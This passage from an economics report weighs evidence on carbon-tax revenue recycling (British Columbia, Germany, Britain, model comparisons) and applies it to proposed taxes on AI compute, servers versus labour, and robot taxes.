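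The loss of 53 cents per dollar is far larger than the loss of about 7 cents in the earlier example of a 10 percent tax on training, probably in large part because people respond more strongly to the carbon tax. It eliminates more than a third of emissions, whereas the training example assumed a reduction of a tenth. The larger reduction may still be worth its cost. *Macroeconomic Analysis of Federal Carbon Taxes*, a later brief by Goulder and co-authors, concludes that a carbon tax paired with a corporate tax cut would easily pass a cost-benefit test.

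Schöb warned that the accompanying tax cut could bring back some of the harm. In these simulations it did, but only slightly. By 2030, emissions were 21.6 percent below their 2012 level when the revenue was returned as equal payments and 21.2 percent below it when the revenue funded a corporate tax cut.

### What drives the results

The tax cuts disappoint partly because other taxes bring in less, as described earlier. Higher prices also make public purchases and benefits more expensive. Goulder and Hafstead therefore used only the remaining revenue for tax cuts. They also tested using the full amount to cut personal taxes, with equal charges on everyone to cover the gap. The loss of GDP then fell from 0.33 percent to 0.03 percent, so ignoring the gap would make the swap look almost free.

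The timing of the tax also matters. With a constant tax of $30 a ton, which raises much more money in the early years, cutting personal income taxes offset 55 percent of the welfare loss, compared with 26 percent under the rising tax. The assumption about how readily people change their working hours had little effect. Raising or lowering it by a quarter changed the welfare loss under the personal tax cut by at most 5 percent.

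Estimates of a carbon tax's cost depend much more on the model used than on what happens to the revenue. *Policy Insights from the EMF 32 Study on U.S. Carbon Tax Scenarios* (Barron, Fawcett and colleagues, 2018) compared 11 models of the American economy. For a tax that began at $25 a ton, the welfare cost in 2025 for each ton of emissions avoided ranged from about $5 to $140 when households received equal payments, $5 to $75 with a labour tax cut, and $5 to $60 with a capital tax cut.

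In all but one model, a carbon tax reduced GDP by less when the revenue funded cuts in labour or capital taxes than when it was returned as equal payments. With the tax cuts, GDP rose in some models. Barron and colleagues attribute these double dividends largely to which inefficiencies a model includes and how much the supply of labour and capital responds to taxation. Cutting taxes on investment brings a large gain in models where those taxes start very high. If workers can bargain to protect their real wages, as in a British simulation by Turner and colleagues (2022), the carbon tax does more damage and recycling the revenue can offset only part of it.

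Most of these models leave out some inefficiencies. Goulder and Hafstead assume that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever the tax. They note that their cost estimates are too high if a carbon tax leads companies to do research that is worth more to society than to investors.

Even the weak form can fail in a model with several distortions, because reducing one may worsen another. Babiker, Metcalf and Reilly (2002), in *Tax Distortions and Global Climate Policy*, found that it failed in a number of European countries and warned against applying one country's results to another.

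The best use of the revenue is different in models with rich and poor households. Four of the 11 models tracked households by income. In these, the poorest fifth lost between 0.1 and 0.9 percent of their consumption, counting leisure as consumption, when the government cut labour taxes, but roughly broke even or gained slightly with equal payments. Fried, Novan and Peterman (2024), in *Understanding the Inequality and Welfare Impacts of Carbon Tax Policies*, found it best to spend two-thirds of the revenue on lower taxes on capital income and the rest on making the labour income tax more progressive. Douenne, in *Optimal Fiscal Policy in a Climate-Economy Model with Heterogeneous Households*, would split the revenue evenly between reducing tax distortions and increasing transfers. He also found that the best carbon tax equals, on average, the harm from emissions, as Jacobs and de Mooij would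 expect when taxes exist to redistribute income.

Goulder, Hafstead and colleagues (2019) found that compensating poor households reduced efficiency about ten times as much when the rest of the revenue went to corporate tax cuts as when it went to other uses. The loss was larger because each dollar of compensation left a dollar less for the tax cut that raised efficiency the most.

### Counting the simulations

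Freire-González (2018), in *Environmental taxation and the double dividend hypothesis in CGE modelling literature*, reviewed 69 simulations from 40 studies. The environment improved in almost all of them, and 55 percent also showed an economic gain. He considered this second dividend still an open question.

The 55 percent is a share of simulations, not the probability that a new swap would succeed. Economists choose which swaps to simulate, and they tend to pick promising ones. One study can also contribute several simulations that share the same assumptions. An improvement in "economic conditions" is also a looser test than Goulder's, which counts everything people give up.

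Maxim (2020), in *Environmental Fiscal Reform and the Possibility of Triple Dividend*, also combined the results of many simulations, counting higher GDP and higher employment as separate dividends. He found stronger evidence for both in Europe than elsewhere. He also found that cutting labour taxes was the most effective use of the revenue, whereas in American models the best use is usually to cut taxes on capital. The two findings are compatible because Maxim's measures include employment, which a labour tax cut raises more, and many European countries tax labour heavily.

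However, *The Equity and Efficiency of Carbon Taxation*, a newer comparison of four models across many countries, found that most of its climate policies caused economic losses, though they also reduced inequality within regions.

### More work and a second dividend

Barron and colleagues found fewer double dividends when they measured welfare than when they measured GDP, because GDP includes what people produce in an extra hour of work but not the free time they give up.

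The worker in the first example produced $40 an hour and took home $30 after tax. Suppose a tax swap leads her to work one more hour. GDP rises by $40, but she valued the hour of free time at about $30, so the gain is only $10. Suppose the new tax also makes production less efficient, which costs $15. GDP is still up by $25, and employment is up too, but people are $5 worse off.

Employment may also rise because a tax has made people poorer, which is not a dividend. For example, a parent might take a second job to pay a higher heating bill.

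An extra job is worth more if it goes to someone who wanted work and could not find it, because that person gives up much less by taking it than someone who had chosen not to work. The 11 models cannot show this because they assume wages adjust until everyone who wants a job has one. Studies of real tax swaps include unemployed people, but most report effects on employment and little about welfare.

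### British Columbia

On July 1, 2008, British Columbia began taxing fuels at C$10 per tonne of the carbon dioxide they release. The rate rose by C$5 a year until it reached C$30 in 2012. The tax covered roughly three-quarters of the province's emissions.

British Columbia's carbon tax law required the finance minister to show every year how tax cuts would return all of the revenue, with a pay cut as the penalty for failing to do so. The province lowered its bottom two personal income tax rates by about 5 percent, cut the general corporate rate from 12 percent to 10 percent by 2011, reduced the rate for small businesses and sent payments to people on low incomes. In the 2012–13 fiscal year, these measures returned C$1.38 billion, while the tax raised C$1.12 billion.

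*British Columbia's Revenue-Neutral Carbon Tax* (Murray and Rivers, 2015) reviewed the early research and concluded that the tax had lowered emissions by 5 to 15 percent, with negligible effects on the economy as a whole. *Jobs and Climate Policy* (Yamazaki, 2017) compared employment in British Columbia's industries with employment in the same industries elsewhere in Canada. Employment fell in industries that used a lot of carbon and competed with foreign producers, such as chemicals, and rose in services such as health care. Yamazaki estimated that the revenue-neutral tax raised total employment by an average of 0.74 percent a year from 2007 to 2013.

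If those gains accumulated, employment would have been about 4.5 percent higher after six years, which seems large for a tax that raised only about half of 1 percent of the province's GDP. By contrast, *On the Labor Market Consequences of Environmental Taxes* (Yip, 2018) used surveys of individual workers and estimated that the swap raised the unemployment rate by about 1.3 percentage points, with the largest effects on less educated men.

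Employment and unemployment can both rise if more people look for work, but the two studies are still hard to reconcile. Both compare British Columbia with other provinces, and the tax began a few months before the worst of the 2008 financial crisis, which did not affect every province equally. Neither study separates the effects of the income tax cuts and the carbon tax, so neither shows whether the recycling gain exceeded the interaction loss.

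The province's promise to return the revenue lasted nine years but weakened over that time. The province raised the general corporate tax rate back to 11 percent in 2013. It also began to count credits for film production and other favoured industries towards the money it had to return. A new government abolished the rule in 2017 so that it could spend further increases in the carbon tax on other things, and the corporate rate rose again to 12 percent in 2018.

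In April 2025, the province ended its carbon tax on consumers' fuel. The lower personal income tax rates that the tax had originally funded were still in force.

### Germany

Germany's ecological tax reform began in April 1999, under a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens. The government introduced a tax on electricity and raised the tax on petrol and diesel by about 3 cents a litre every year for five years. Manufacturers at first paid only a fifth of the standard increases on electricity and heating fuels.

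Most of the revenue went to the public pension system, so the government could lower the contributions that employers and workers pay on wages. The contribution rate fell from 20.3 percent of wages to 19.1 percent in 2001, then rose to 19.5 percent in 2003 as pension costs grew. Without the energy taxes, it would have been about 1.7 points higher that year. Workers saw a cut of only 0.8 points because the rest of the money prevented an increase.

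Economists at DIW Berlin, a research institute, used simulations to estimate that the reform would create up to 250,000 jobs by 2003 and lower carbon dioxide emissions by 2 to 3 percent. Supporters often cite these estimates as if they were observed results.

Manufacturers in Germany paid a lower tax rate on electricity they used above a certain amount. In *Competitiveness Impacts of the German Electricity Tax*, Flues and Lutz (2015) used company data to compare manufacturers just above and just below that amount. They found no clear difference in sales, exports, investment or employment, which suggests the tax did little damage to the companies that paid more of it. The comparison can't measure the effect of the cut in pension contributions, because both groups received it.

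The recycling has lasted longer in Germany than in British Columbia, but it is no longer tied to the tax. The law fixed the extra payment to the pension system for each year until 2003, and since then the payment has grown with wages. The tax on a litre of petrol has stayed the same since 2003 and has lost much of its value to inflation. Pension contributions are still lower than they would be without the payment, but the general budget now covers whatever part of it the energy taxes do not.

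### Britain's climate change levy

In April 2001, the British government began taxing the energy used by businesses and public bodies, but not households, at 0.43 pence per kilowatt-hour of electricity and 0.15 pence per kilowatt-hour of gas. On the same day, it lowered employers' National Insurance contributions, a payroll tax, from 12.2 percent to 11.9 percent. The energy tax raised about £800 million a year at first, somewhat less than the government lost from the payroll tax cut.

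Energy-intensive companies could get an 80 percent discount on the levy by agreeing to energy-saving targets. *The Impact of a Carbon Tax on Manufacturing* (Martin, de Preux and Wagner, 2014) compared factories that paid the full levy with factories that had the discount. Paying the full levy reduced a factory's electricity use by about a fifth and had no statistically significant effect on its employment, revenue or chance of closing.

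This is some of the best evidence that an energy tax can achieve its purpose without destroying jobs, but it is not evidence for a second dividend. Both kinds of factory received the same payroll tax cut, so comparing them doesn't measure the cut's effect. A tax swap could leave employment at the taxed factories unchanged and still make people worse off overall.

The payroll tax cut did not last. In April 2003, the government raised employers' contributions by a full percentage point to pay for health care, more than three times the cut of two years earlier. The rate has been 15 percent since April 2025, and businesses still pay the levy. The rate might have been even higher without the levy, so this doesn't prove that the government kept the money. But employers have no way to check, and after the first year or two a government has little evidence to show that it is keeping a promise to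 return the revenue.

### Applying the evidence to compute

The logic of recycling revenue applies to compute taxes as well as carbon taxes, and so does the gap between what a tax collects and what the government can return. But the estimated responses to carbon taxes don't carry over to compute. In the 11 American models, 72 to 91 percent of the reduction in emissions came from electricity generation, where companies can burn gas instead of coal or build wind farms. Economists have decades of data on how companies respond to fuel prices, but little comparable evidence on how AI developers would respond to a tax on training. In the earlier example, the gross cost of a training tax ranged from $60 million to $1.7 billion depending on that response alone.

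Compute also grows much faster than fuel use. Barron and colleagues thought that results beyond 2030 were too uncertain to guide policy design, even though power plants and houses last for decades. If spending on training grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, as it did until 2024, a 10 percent tax that raises $10 billion in one year would raise $24 billion the next. If Congress cut the payroll tax by $24 billion in advance, as a rule like British Columbia's would require, and spending grew by only 50 percent, the compute tax would raise $15 billion, leaving a $9 billion gap. Congress could avoid this by fixing the size of the payroll tax cut, as Germany did with its pension payment, but any unexpected revenue would then be available for other purposes.

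A compute tax would also depend on very few companies. If OpenAI accounts for about a quarter of leading developers' spending on training, moving its training abroad would cost the government about a quarter of the revenue. The effects of the tax would also be hard to measure. Martin and colleagues could compare thousands of factories, some with a discount and some without. Nobody could repeat such a study for training, because there are only a handful of leading developers and each changes its plans every few months for reasons unrelated to tax.

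## When computing equipment is taxed more lightly than labour

In Bovenberg and de Mooij's simple economy, the government taxed everything evenly before it introduced the special tax. Real governments tax wages, profits and purchases at many different rates. If they tax one thing too heavily and another too lightly, moving some of the burden from the first to the second leaves people better off, even if the change doesn't reduce any harm.

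A few years later, the same two economists found such a case in *Environmental Taxes, International Capital Mobility and Inefficient Tax Systems* (De Mooij and Bovenberg, 1998). They began with an economy that uses only labour and a polluting input, and again found that cutting pollution conflicts with raising revenue efficiently. When they added capital, a green tax reform could raise private incomes as well as improve the environment.

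Suppose the last dollar of payroll tax costs society $1.15 and the last dollar of tax on equipment costs $1.03. Raising $1 billion more from equipment and $1 billion less from wages then saves society about $120 million. Further shifts save less, because the cost of the last dollar raised from equipment rises and the cost of the last dollar raised from wages falls.

The same move does damage if capital is already the overtaxed factor. In Goulder and Hafstead's model, an extra dollar raised through the corporate tax wastes 60 cents more than one raised through the personal income tax, so moving $1 billion from the personal to the corporate tax would lose about $600 million. They modelled the 2013 tax code, when the corporate rate was 35 percent. The rate is now 21 percent, and companies can deduct the cost of equipment sooner.

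### Spending that the income tax favours

A second dividend can also come from how people spend their pay. American employers can provide health insurance free of income and payroll tax. A worker who keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar of wages will therefore choose $100 of insurance over $100 of wages even if she values the insurance at only $61.

A lower wage tax weakens this preference. If workers respond by exchanging $1 billion of such insurance for wages, they are about as well off as before, and the government collects roughly $400 million in tax on the extra wages. In *Tax deductions, environmental policy, and the "double dividend" hypothesis*, Parry and Bento (2000) added tax-favoured spending to the standard analysis and found that replacing part of the income tax with a pollution tax could then produce a strong double dividend.

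This gain comes from the tax cut, which a compute tax, a carbon tax or a sales tax could fund equally well. Congress could also reduce the same waste by limiting the exemption for insurance. The gain therefore supports cutting wage taxes more than it supports taxing compute. If computing equipment is undertaxed, that would be a reason to tax compute in particular.

### Tax rates on workers and machines

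Economists usually measure the tax on a machine using an investment that is only just worth making. If a server has to earn 5 percent a year after wear and tear for its owners to keep 4 percent after tax, the effective tax rate is 20 percent. For a worker, the effective rate is the share of what her employer pays that goes to taxes and brings her no benefit.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated both rates for the United States and calculated which rates would be best:

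| | Labour | Equipment and software |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | about 25.5% | about 20% |
| 2010s | about 25.5% | about 10% |
| After the 2017 tax law | about 25.5% | about 5% |
| Best rates, by their estimate | 18.2% | 26.7% (all capital) |

The labour rate combines the payroll tax with an average income tax of about 10 percent for people outside the top 5 percent of earners. Studies suggest that workers value each dollar their employers spend on benefits at about 65 cents, so the rate also includes the 35 cents lost. Adding the public support that people lose when they find work would raise the rate to about 33.5 percent.

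Acemoglu and colleagues find that the best rate is lower for labour because they assume that work and saving respond about equally to taxes, and that problems in the labour market already keep employment too low. Moving to the best rates would raise employment by 4 percent. Welfare would rise by much less, equivalent to 0.38 percent of consumption, because people who work more give up free time.

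Based on these estimates, Acemoglu and colleagues recommend that a government unable to cut labour taxes put a 12.9 percent tax on automating tasks that people do almost as cheaply, and slightly reduce the general tax on capital, from 10 percent to 8.4. They would rather not discourage machines that do a job far better than people, because those machines can raise the demand for workers in other jobs. A compute tax differs from this proposal because it falls on every chip hour, whichever kind of automation the chips are used for.

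Their 5 percent figure assumed that companies could deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year they bought it. That deduction began to shrink in 2023, but Congress restored it in 2025. Michel (2026), in the Cato Institute article *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, writes that the new law covers equipment, research and factories, while other buildings still take three to four decades to write off. The 5 percent figure is therefore a reasonable guide again for servers, but not for the buildings that house them.

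Many states also exempt data centres from sales tax on their equipment. In northern Virginia, where the rate is about 6 percent, the exemption saves about $6,000 on a $100,000 server. Virginia's exemption costs the state more than three times what its new electricity tax can raise in a year. Faivre and Cen report that Ohio and Utah have moved to limit such incentives or attach conditions to them.

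### A server and a worker

Suppose an insurer can process claims using either a worker who costs $100,000 a year or servers that cost the same to use. At the 25.5 percent rate, the tax on the worker is $25,500.

The tax on the servers is far smaller. Suppose each $100,000 of servers loses $25,000 of its value in a year, and investors want a return of $4,000 after tax. At an effective rate of 5 percent, the servers have to earn $29,211, of which $211 is tax. The insurer's $100,000 would pay for a year's use of about $342,000 worth of servers, and the tax on them would be about $720.

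The comparison between $25,500 and $720 is misleading, however. Most of what the insurer pays for the servers covers their wear and tear. That money goes to the people who design and build them, and they pay taxes on their wages and profits. Albrecht cites a similar comparison by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, in which a company with 1,000 workers pays more tax than a company that earns the same revenue with 1,000 machines. Brynjolfsson's comparison is true of the two companies, but it leaves out the taxes that the machines' makers paid.

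A compute tax of about 4 percent on the cost of using servers would raise the effective tax rate on their return to 25.5 percent, the same as the rate on labour. Each $100,000 of servers would then have to earn $30,369 instead of $29,211. A 10 percent tax would raise the effective rate to about 44 percent. The effect is this large because the tax falls on the whole cost of using the server, including wear and tear, while the effective rate compares the tax only with the return.

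Investors may want a higher return from AI than the 4 percent assumed here. If they wanted 12 percent, a compute tax of about 9 percent would raise the effective tax rate on computing equipment to the rate on labour, and a 10 percent tax would raise it to 27 percent. Unequal tax rates could therefore justify a modest compute tax, but not one of 20 or 30 percent.

### Whether an immediate write-off is a subsidy

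Michel argues that immediate write-offs treat equipment and labour equally, because companies can also deduct wages in the year they pay them. Muresianu makes the same argument for the Tax Foundation in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, and adds that companies still cannot deduct the full real cost of most long-lived assets.

Suppose a server costs $100,000, earns $110,000 after a year and is then worthless. With no tax, its owners earn 10 percent. With a 21 percent tax and an immediate write-off, they save $21,000 in tax when they buy the server, so they put in only $79,000 of their own money. A year later they pay $23,100 in tax on the $110,000 and keep $86,900, which is again 10 percent more than they put in.

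The government has in effect bought 21 percent of the server and received 21 percent of what it earned. The write-off therefore cuts the company's effective tax rate on an ordinary return to zero, but not below it. If the server earned $130,000, the government would collect $27,300, so it still takes a share of unusually high profits. If the owners had to wait a year to deduct the cost, they would pay $2,100 on their $10,000 profit, an effective rate of 21 percent.

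So Michel is right that a write-off alone is not a subsidy. He is less convincing when he says that Acemoglu and colleagues found a low tax on capital because they mishandled the timing of deductions. Their formula adjusts for timing, and it gives the same answer as the example for a company that sells shares to finance a server. The company's own rate is zero, and the only tax left is the one shareholders pay on dividends and capital gains, which Acemoglu and colleagues put at about 15 percent on average.

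Michel also cites estimates that taxes take roughly 25 to 35 percent of the return on investment, against an average federal rate of 17 percent on labour. These are average rates, and the investment figure includes tax on unusually high profits. They can be consistent with the estimates from Acemoglu and colleagues, who measure the tax on a server that is only just worth buying, because that is the rate that matters when a company decides whether to buy one more.

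### What borrowing changes

A company that borrows can also deduct the interest. If it borrows the $79,000 at 10 percent, it owes $7,900 in interest, and deducting this saves $1,659 in tax. The company now needs only $107,900 from the server to break even. The lender receives 10 percent, but the server earns only 7.9 percent, and taxpayers cover the difference. The government gets back the $21,000 it contributed and earns nothing on it.

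This is a subsidy, though the tax lenders pay on their interest income offsets much of it. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that this tax averages about 17 percent, which brings the overall rate in the example to about −5 percent. They also found that corporations paid an average of only 17.5 percent of their profits in tax in 2018. At that rate, deducting interest is worth less and the subsidy almost disappears. Federal law also limits most large companies' interest deductions to roughly 30 percent of earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

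Ending the interest deduction for equipment that companies write off at once would remove the subsidy without a tax on computing, and companies would keep the write-off. Korinek and Lockwood describe a tax that works this way, with full write-offs but no deduction for interest. In theory, it falls only on returns above the ordinary rate. Anyone who defends write-offs as neutral has good reason to support this change, since combining them with the interest deduction creates the subsidy.

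Write-offs are worth less to companies without taxable profits, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They have to wait for a profitable year to use the deduction, and the government pays no interest for the delay. But they rent much of their computing from profitable cloud companies, which can use the write-off immediately and pass on some of the saving through lower prices.

### The case against taxing business inputs

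In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved the production-efficiency theorem. If a government can tax final purchases at whatever rates it chooses and can tax pure profits, it should leave business inputs untaxed. Taxes on what consumers buy can have any effect on them that an input tax would, without pushing businesses towards costlier ways of working.

Suppose an insurer can settle a claim with $10 of computing or $11 of clerical work. A 20 percent compute tax raises the cost of computing to $12, so the insurer uses clerical work. It spends $11 to settle a claim that it could have settled for $10, and the government collects no compute tax on the claim. If the government taxed insurance policies instead, the insurer would still choose the cheaper method.

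But the clerk's $11 includes tax at 25.5 percent, so she receives only $8.20, and her time may be worth no more than that to her. If she would otherwise do $11 of work for another employer, having her settle the claim wastes $1, as the theorem implies. If she would otherwise not work, settling the claim by computer uses $10 of computing to save time worth $8.20, and the compute tax prevents that $1.80 waste.

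Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether people who lose work to machines find other jobs. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* argues that Acemoglu and colleagues' view of self-checkout machines ignores the productive things that cashiers could do instead. Acemoglu and colleagues accept the theorem for a government that has already set the best taxes on labour and capital, but depart from it because they think the United States taxes labour too heavily and capital too lightly.

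Michel doubts that the payroll tax pushes companies towards machines, because economists generally think that workers bear most of it through lower pay. A worker then costs an employer the same, relative to a machine, as without the tax. This is right if people work the same hours whatever they are paid. The more they cut their hours when their pay falls, the more of the tax employers bear, and the stronger the push towards machines.

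This theorem is one reason Korinek and Lockwood, who class a compute tax as a tax on capital, advise against it for now. A tax on the ordinary return to capital also penalises people for waiting to spend. Money that earns 5 percent a year grows to 4.3 times its value in 30 years. If taxes cut the return to 4 percent, it grows to only 3.2 times, which has the same effect as a 25 percent tax on what the saver can buy at the end. In their model, the government can replace the tax on capital returns with a higher tax on consumption, adjust the wage tax so that work pays as much as before, and make some people better off and nobody worse off.

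They allow for exceptions, including taxes on unusually high profits from chips and taxes that steer inventors towards technology that helps workers. But even for the distant future in which compute taxes become important, they advise exempting AI development, which would remove training from the tax.

The theorem is an argument against raising revenue by taxing computing at more than the harm it does. It does not rule out a corrective tax, such as $1 on a chip hour that does $1 of harm, because such a tax improves the way businesses produce.

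### Costs that pass through supply chains

Michel and Albrecht also warn that a tax on computing compounds as one company sells to the next. Albrecht compares it to a 10 percent tariff on car parts, which he says becomes an effective 30 percent tax on the finished car.

However, a single tax usually becomes a smaller share of the price as it passes from one product to the next. If computing accounts for 20 percent of the cost of an AI service, and AI services account for 5 percent of the cost of insurance, a 10 percent compute tax raises the cost of insurance by 0.1 percent. Even if every company adds a fixed percentage for profit, the price of the final product cannot rise by more than 10 percent. Similarly, a 10 percent tariff on parts could not make a car 30 percent more expensive through higher costs alone.

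Compounding becomes a problem when governments tax several stages of production. A 10 percent tax on computing and a 3 percent tax on AI revenue could together add 13.3 percent to the price of a service whose only cost was computing, because the second tax also falls on the first. Taxes can also compound when developers use AI to write training data for the next model, since they pay the tax on both rounds of computing.

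A better objection is that the tax would affect some products more than others. If two products each cost $100 to make, but one uses $20 of computing and the other $2, a 10% tax on computing adds $2 to the cost of the first and 20 cents to the second. Customers will shift towards the second even if neither does any harm. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington research group, warns in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that the tax would slow the spread of useful AI in areas such as drug development and weather forecasting. In *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation*, it calls a tax on compute, tokens or automation "not a neutral tax reform", because a company would pay more the more it used AI to improve its work.

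This is a strong objection to a general tax on chips or electricity. It is a weaker objection to a tax on the largest training runs, because that tax would affect companies that use finished models only if developers passed it on.

### South Korea's smaller tax credit

In 2018 South Korea did something similar to taxing machines more heavily when it reduced a long-standing tax credit for automated equipment, including robots. The share of the equipment's cost that companies could subtract from their tax bills fell from 5 percent to 3 percent for medium-sized companies and from 3 percent to 1 percent for large ones, but stayed at 7 percent for small ones.

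The credit was a subsidy because companies received it on top of their normal deductions for the equipment. Braun (2026), in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, calculates that for a $100,000 machine, even a 3 percent credit is worth more than deducting 40 percent of the cost in the first year, because an early deduction only replaces a later one.

Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025) found in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* that, after the change, Korean industries installed about 30 percent fewer robots than the same industries in Japan, allowing for earlier differences. Among similar Korean companies, those with the reduced credit cut their yearly investment by about 3 percent of their total assets compared with those that kept the full credit.

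The effect on jobs is less clear. The 2025 summary of the study reports that affected companies hired more workers. In the fuller version a year later, Braun and her co-authors could not distinguish the average effect from zero. Employment rose only at companies that could easily raise money. Sales and profits improved at those companies too, which suggests that the credit had led them to buy machines that were not worth their cost. Companies that were short of money invested less. A separate study by Kang and colleagues, which Braun describes, found that employment rose by 3.8 percent at a group of mid-sized companies while earnings per worker fell.

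The fall in robot installations seems too large for the change in the credit to explain by itself. By Braun's figures, the change raised the cost of a $100,000 robot to a medium-sized company, after tax benefits, from about $75,500 to $77,500, or less than 3 percent. The new government was also raising other taxes on large companies and their owners, and it cut a similar credit for safety equipment. Companies may have expected further increases. The 30 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how AI developers would respond to a compute tax.

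The study is still some of the best evidence that ending a tax break can improve investment. It fits the formula for the simple economy, in which a small cut in a subsidy produces a gain even if the subsidised good does no harm. But sales and profits rose at only some of the companies, and such increases do not measure welfare.

### Ending a tax break or adding a tax

Albrecht would correct any bias towards machines before taxing them. Governments could start with their existing tax breaks, but some are worth much less than they seem. Ramzanali reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta received about $68 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025 and paid between 1.4 and 7.9 percent of their profits in federal income tax.

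Part of equipment's tax advantage is only a delay in paying tax. Writing off a $100,000 server at once saves a company $21,000 in tax in the first year, compared with $4,200 if it spreads the deduction evenly over five years. But it then pays $4,200 more tax in each of the next four years. At an interest rate of 4 percent, the lasting gain is about $1,550, less than a tenth of the extra saving in the first year. Ending the write-off would therefore affect the company about as much as a 2 percent rise in the server's price, while ending a sales tax exemption like Virginia's would add 6 percent to the price.

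The sales tax exemption also favours data centres over other businesses. A law firm in northern Virginia pays $106 for $100 worth of computers, so it buys only those worth at least $106 to it. A data centre pays $100 and will buy computers worth only $101 to it. Moving one such purchase from the data centre to the law firm would gain at least $5. Virginia could close the gap by taxing or exempting both. Under the production-efficiency theorem, exempting both is better, but only taxing both would raise money to cut other taxes.

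Ending an exemption is easier to administer than a new tax, because the state already collects sales tax and nobody has to define an AI chip or count operations. If the purpose is to raise money without favouring one industry, ending the exemption is probably better. It would do little to make AI safer, because it would affect servers that store photographs as much as servers that train the most capable models, and it would not apply to chips companies already own.

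The federal research credit is a more relevant tax break for training, since companies can claim it on the computers they rent for research. Under one common method, the credit is 14 percent of research spending above half the average of the previous three years. If a developer's spending grew by a factor of 2.4 each year and all of it qualified, the credit would be about 12 percent of that year's spending, or about 10 percent after a matching reduction in the developer's deductions. A 10 percent training tax would then roughly cancel the subsidy, although a developer without taxable profits has to wait to use the credit.

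Congress could achieve much the same by ending the research credit for computing rented for the largest training runs. This would not affect companies that train models on their own chips, because they cannot claim the credit for those chips. The change might also go too far, because Congress subsidises research partly because it benefits people who do not pay for it. If those benefits are worth 10 percent of the cost of training, removing the credit produces a gain only to the extent that training also does harm.

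## When AI replaces workers or jobs are scarce

The interaction loss, which cancelled the gain from a lower wage tax in the simple economy, arises when computing helps people do their jobs. If AI does the jobs instead, taxing it could increase demand for workers, raising their pay and the government's wage tax revenue.

### Helping workers or replacing them

Suppose an office spends $1,000 a day on staff and $100 on AI, and the government taxes the AI at 10 percent. If the AI helps the staff work faster, and the office's investors could earn as much elsewhere, total staff pay eventually falls by $10 a day. With a 40 percent wage tax, the government collects $10 a day in compute tax but loses $4 in wage tax.

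Now suppose the AI processes claims that clerks could process. The tax makes clerks cheaper relative to AI, so offices compete for them and this office's wage bill rises by $5. The government collects another $2 in wage tax. The owners are $15 worse off because they pay the $10 compute tax and $5 more in wages.

The table uses the earlier figure of 1.154 for M and leaves out the direct cost, which is negligible for a small tax:

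| | AI helps the staff | AI replaces staff |
|---|---|---|
| Change in pay before tax | −$10 | +$5 |
| Owners' loss | $0 | $15 |
| Revenue-recycling gain | $1.54 | $1.54 |
| Tax-interaction effect | −$1.54 | +$0.77 |
| Total | $0 | +$2.31 |

The interaction effect has changed from a loss to a gain, and there is a strong double dividend, but only because the owners bear the tax. If they raise their prices instead, their customers pay the tax, and most of those customers are workers.

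A compute tax comes entirely out of real wages if no company earns more than it needs to stay in business and all equipment sells at a fixed world price. This is true even if AI can do everything that people can. Clerks may earn more, but other workers lose more than the clerks gain.

Economists disagree about how far this reasoning applies to AI. According to a New York Times article excerpted by TaxProf Blog, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that advanced AI and robotics undermine the usual view that taxing machines hurts workers by depriving them of tools. Albrecht replied that the usual view holds until robots have completely taken over. He is right about average pay if investors and chip suppliers can take their business elsewhere, but if they can't, they may bear enough of the tax for wages to rise.

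A compute tax could fall more heavily on AI that helps people than on AI that replaces them. According to an August 2026 opinion article in GeekWire, a class learning calculus with an AI tutor uses tokens continuously, while a model that replaces a 40-person customer service centre might use relatively few.

### Taxing AI's use and taxing its training

The office in the example paid a tax on using AI. A tax on training, which leaves the cost of running existing models unchanged, would give it no immediate reason to hire more clerks. It might even hire fewer if developers responded by moving chips from training to serving customers, which could make existing models cheaper to use.

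A training tax affects wages later, by delaying better models. Suppose the delay is 18 days, as in the earlier example based on Gan's model, and the better models would raise total wages by 1 percent, or about $100 billion a year, by making workers more productive. The delay would cost workers about $4.9 billion, and the interaction loss would be about $760 million. If the models would instead lower wages by 1 percent, the delay would produce a gain of the same size. The effect of any costs that developers passed on would be added to this loss or gain.

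A tax on the use of AI is better than a tax on innovation if the only concern is that AI widens the gap between high and low wages. Costinot and Werning (2019), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, found that this concern gives governments no additional reason to tax innovation if they can tax the use of the new technology at the right rate. MIT IDE's *When Robots Proliferate, Should Protectionism Prevail?* (2019) summarises their advice as a modest tax on users and none on developers.

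The reasoning is that a well-chosen tax on use already accounts for the effect on wages. With that tax in place, better technology benefits society as it would in an economy without distortions, and slowing its development would waste that benefit. But governments have not set such a tax, and Costinot and Werning did not consider technology that might cause a catastrophe. The danger of training a model can still justify a training tax, but wage inequality is a poor reason for one.

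### What economists found about taxing robots

Most research on taxing machines that replace workers is about robots. Researchers have to explain why the production-efficiency theorem, which implies that governments should not tax business inputs, might not apply. The theorem assumes that a government can tax each kind of labour at its own rate, but an income tax depends on what people earn, not on which job they do.

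Suppose a clerk earns $20 an hour, or $800 for a 40-hour week, and an engineer earns $50 an hour. If the government is generous to people who earn $800 a week, the engineer could qualify by working only 16 hours. Now suppose a robot tax raises the clerk's pay to $22 an hour and lowers the engineer's to $48. The engineer would have to work more than 18 hours to match the clerk's new weekly pay of $880, so cutting back is less tempting. The government can then do more for clerks without losing as much of the engineers' work. The robot tax has made the income tax less harmful, which is the opposite of the usual interaction effect.

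In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2017), Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro modelled workers who choose between routine and other jobs when young and can't switch later. In a 2020 revision, they put the best robot tax at 5.1 percent for the decade starting in 2018, 2.2 percent for the next and 0.6 percent for the third. The tax falls to zero once the workers who had already chosen routine jobs retire. Protecting later generations in the same way would discourage them from learning other skills.

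A government might not keep to this plan. In every later decade, some people will be stuck in routine jobs, and taxing robots would again help them. If young people expect the government to tax robots again, fewer of them will train for non-routine work.

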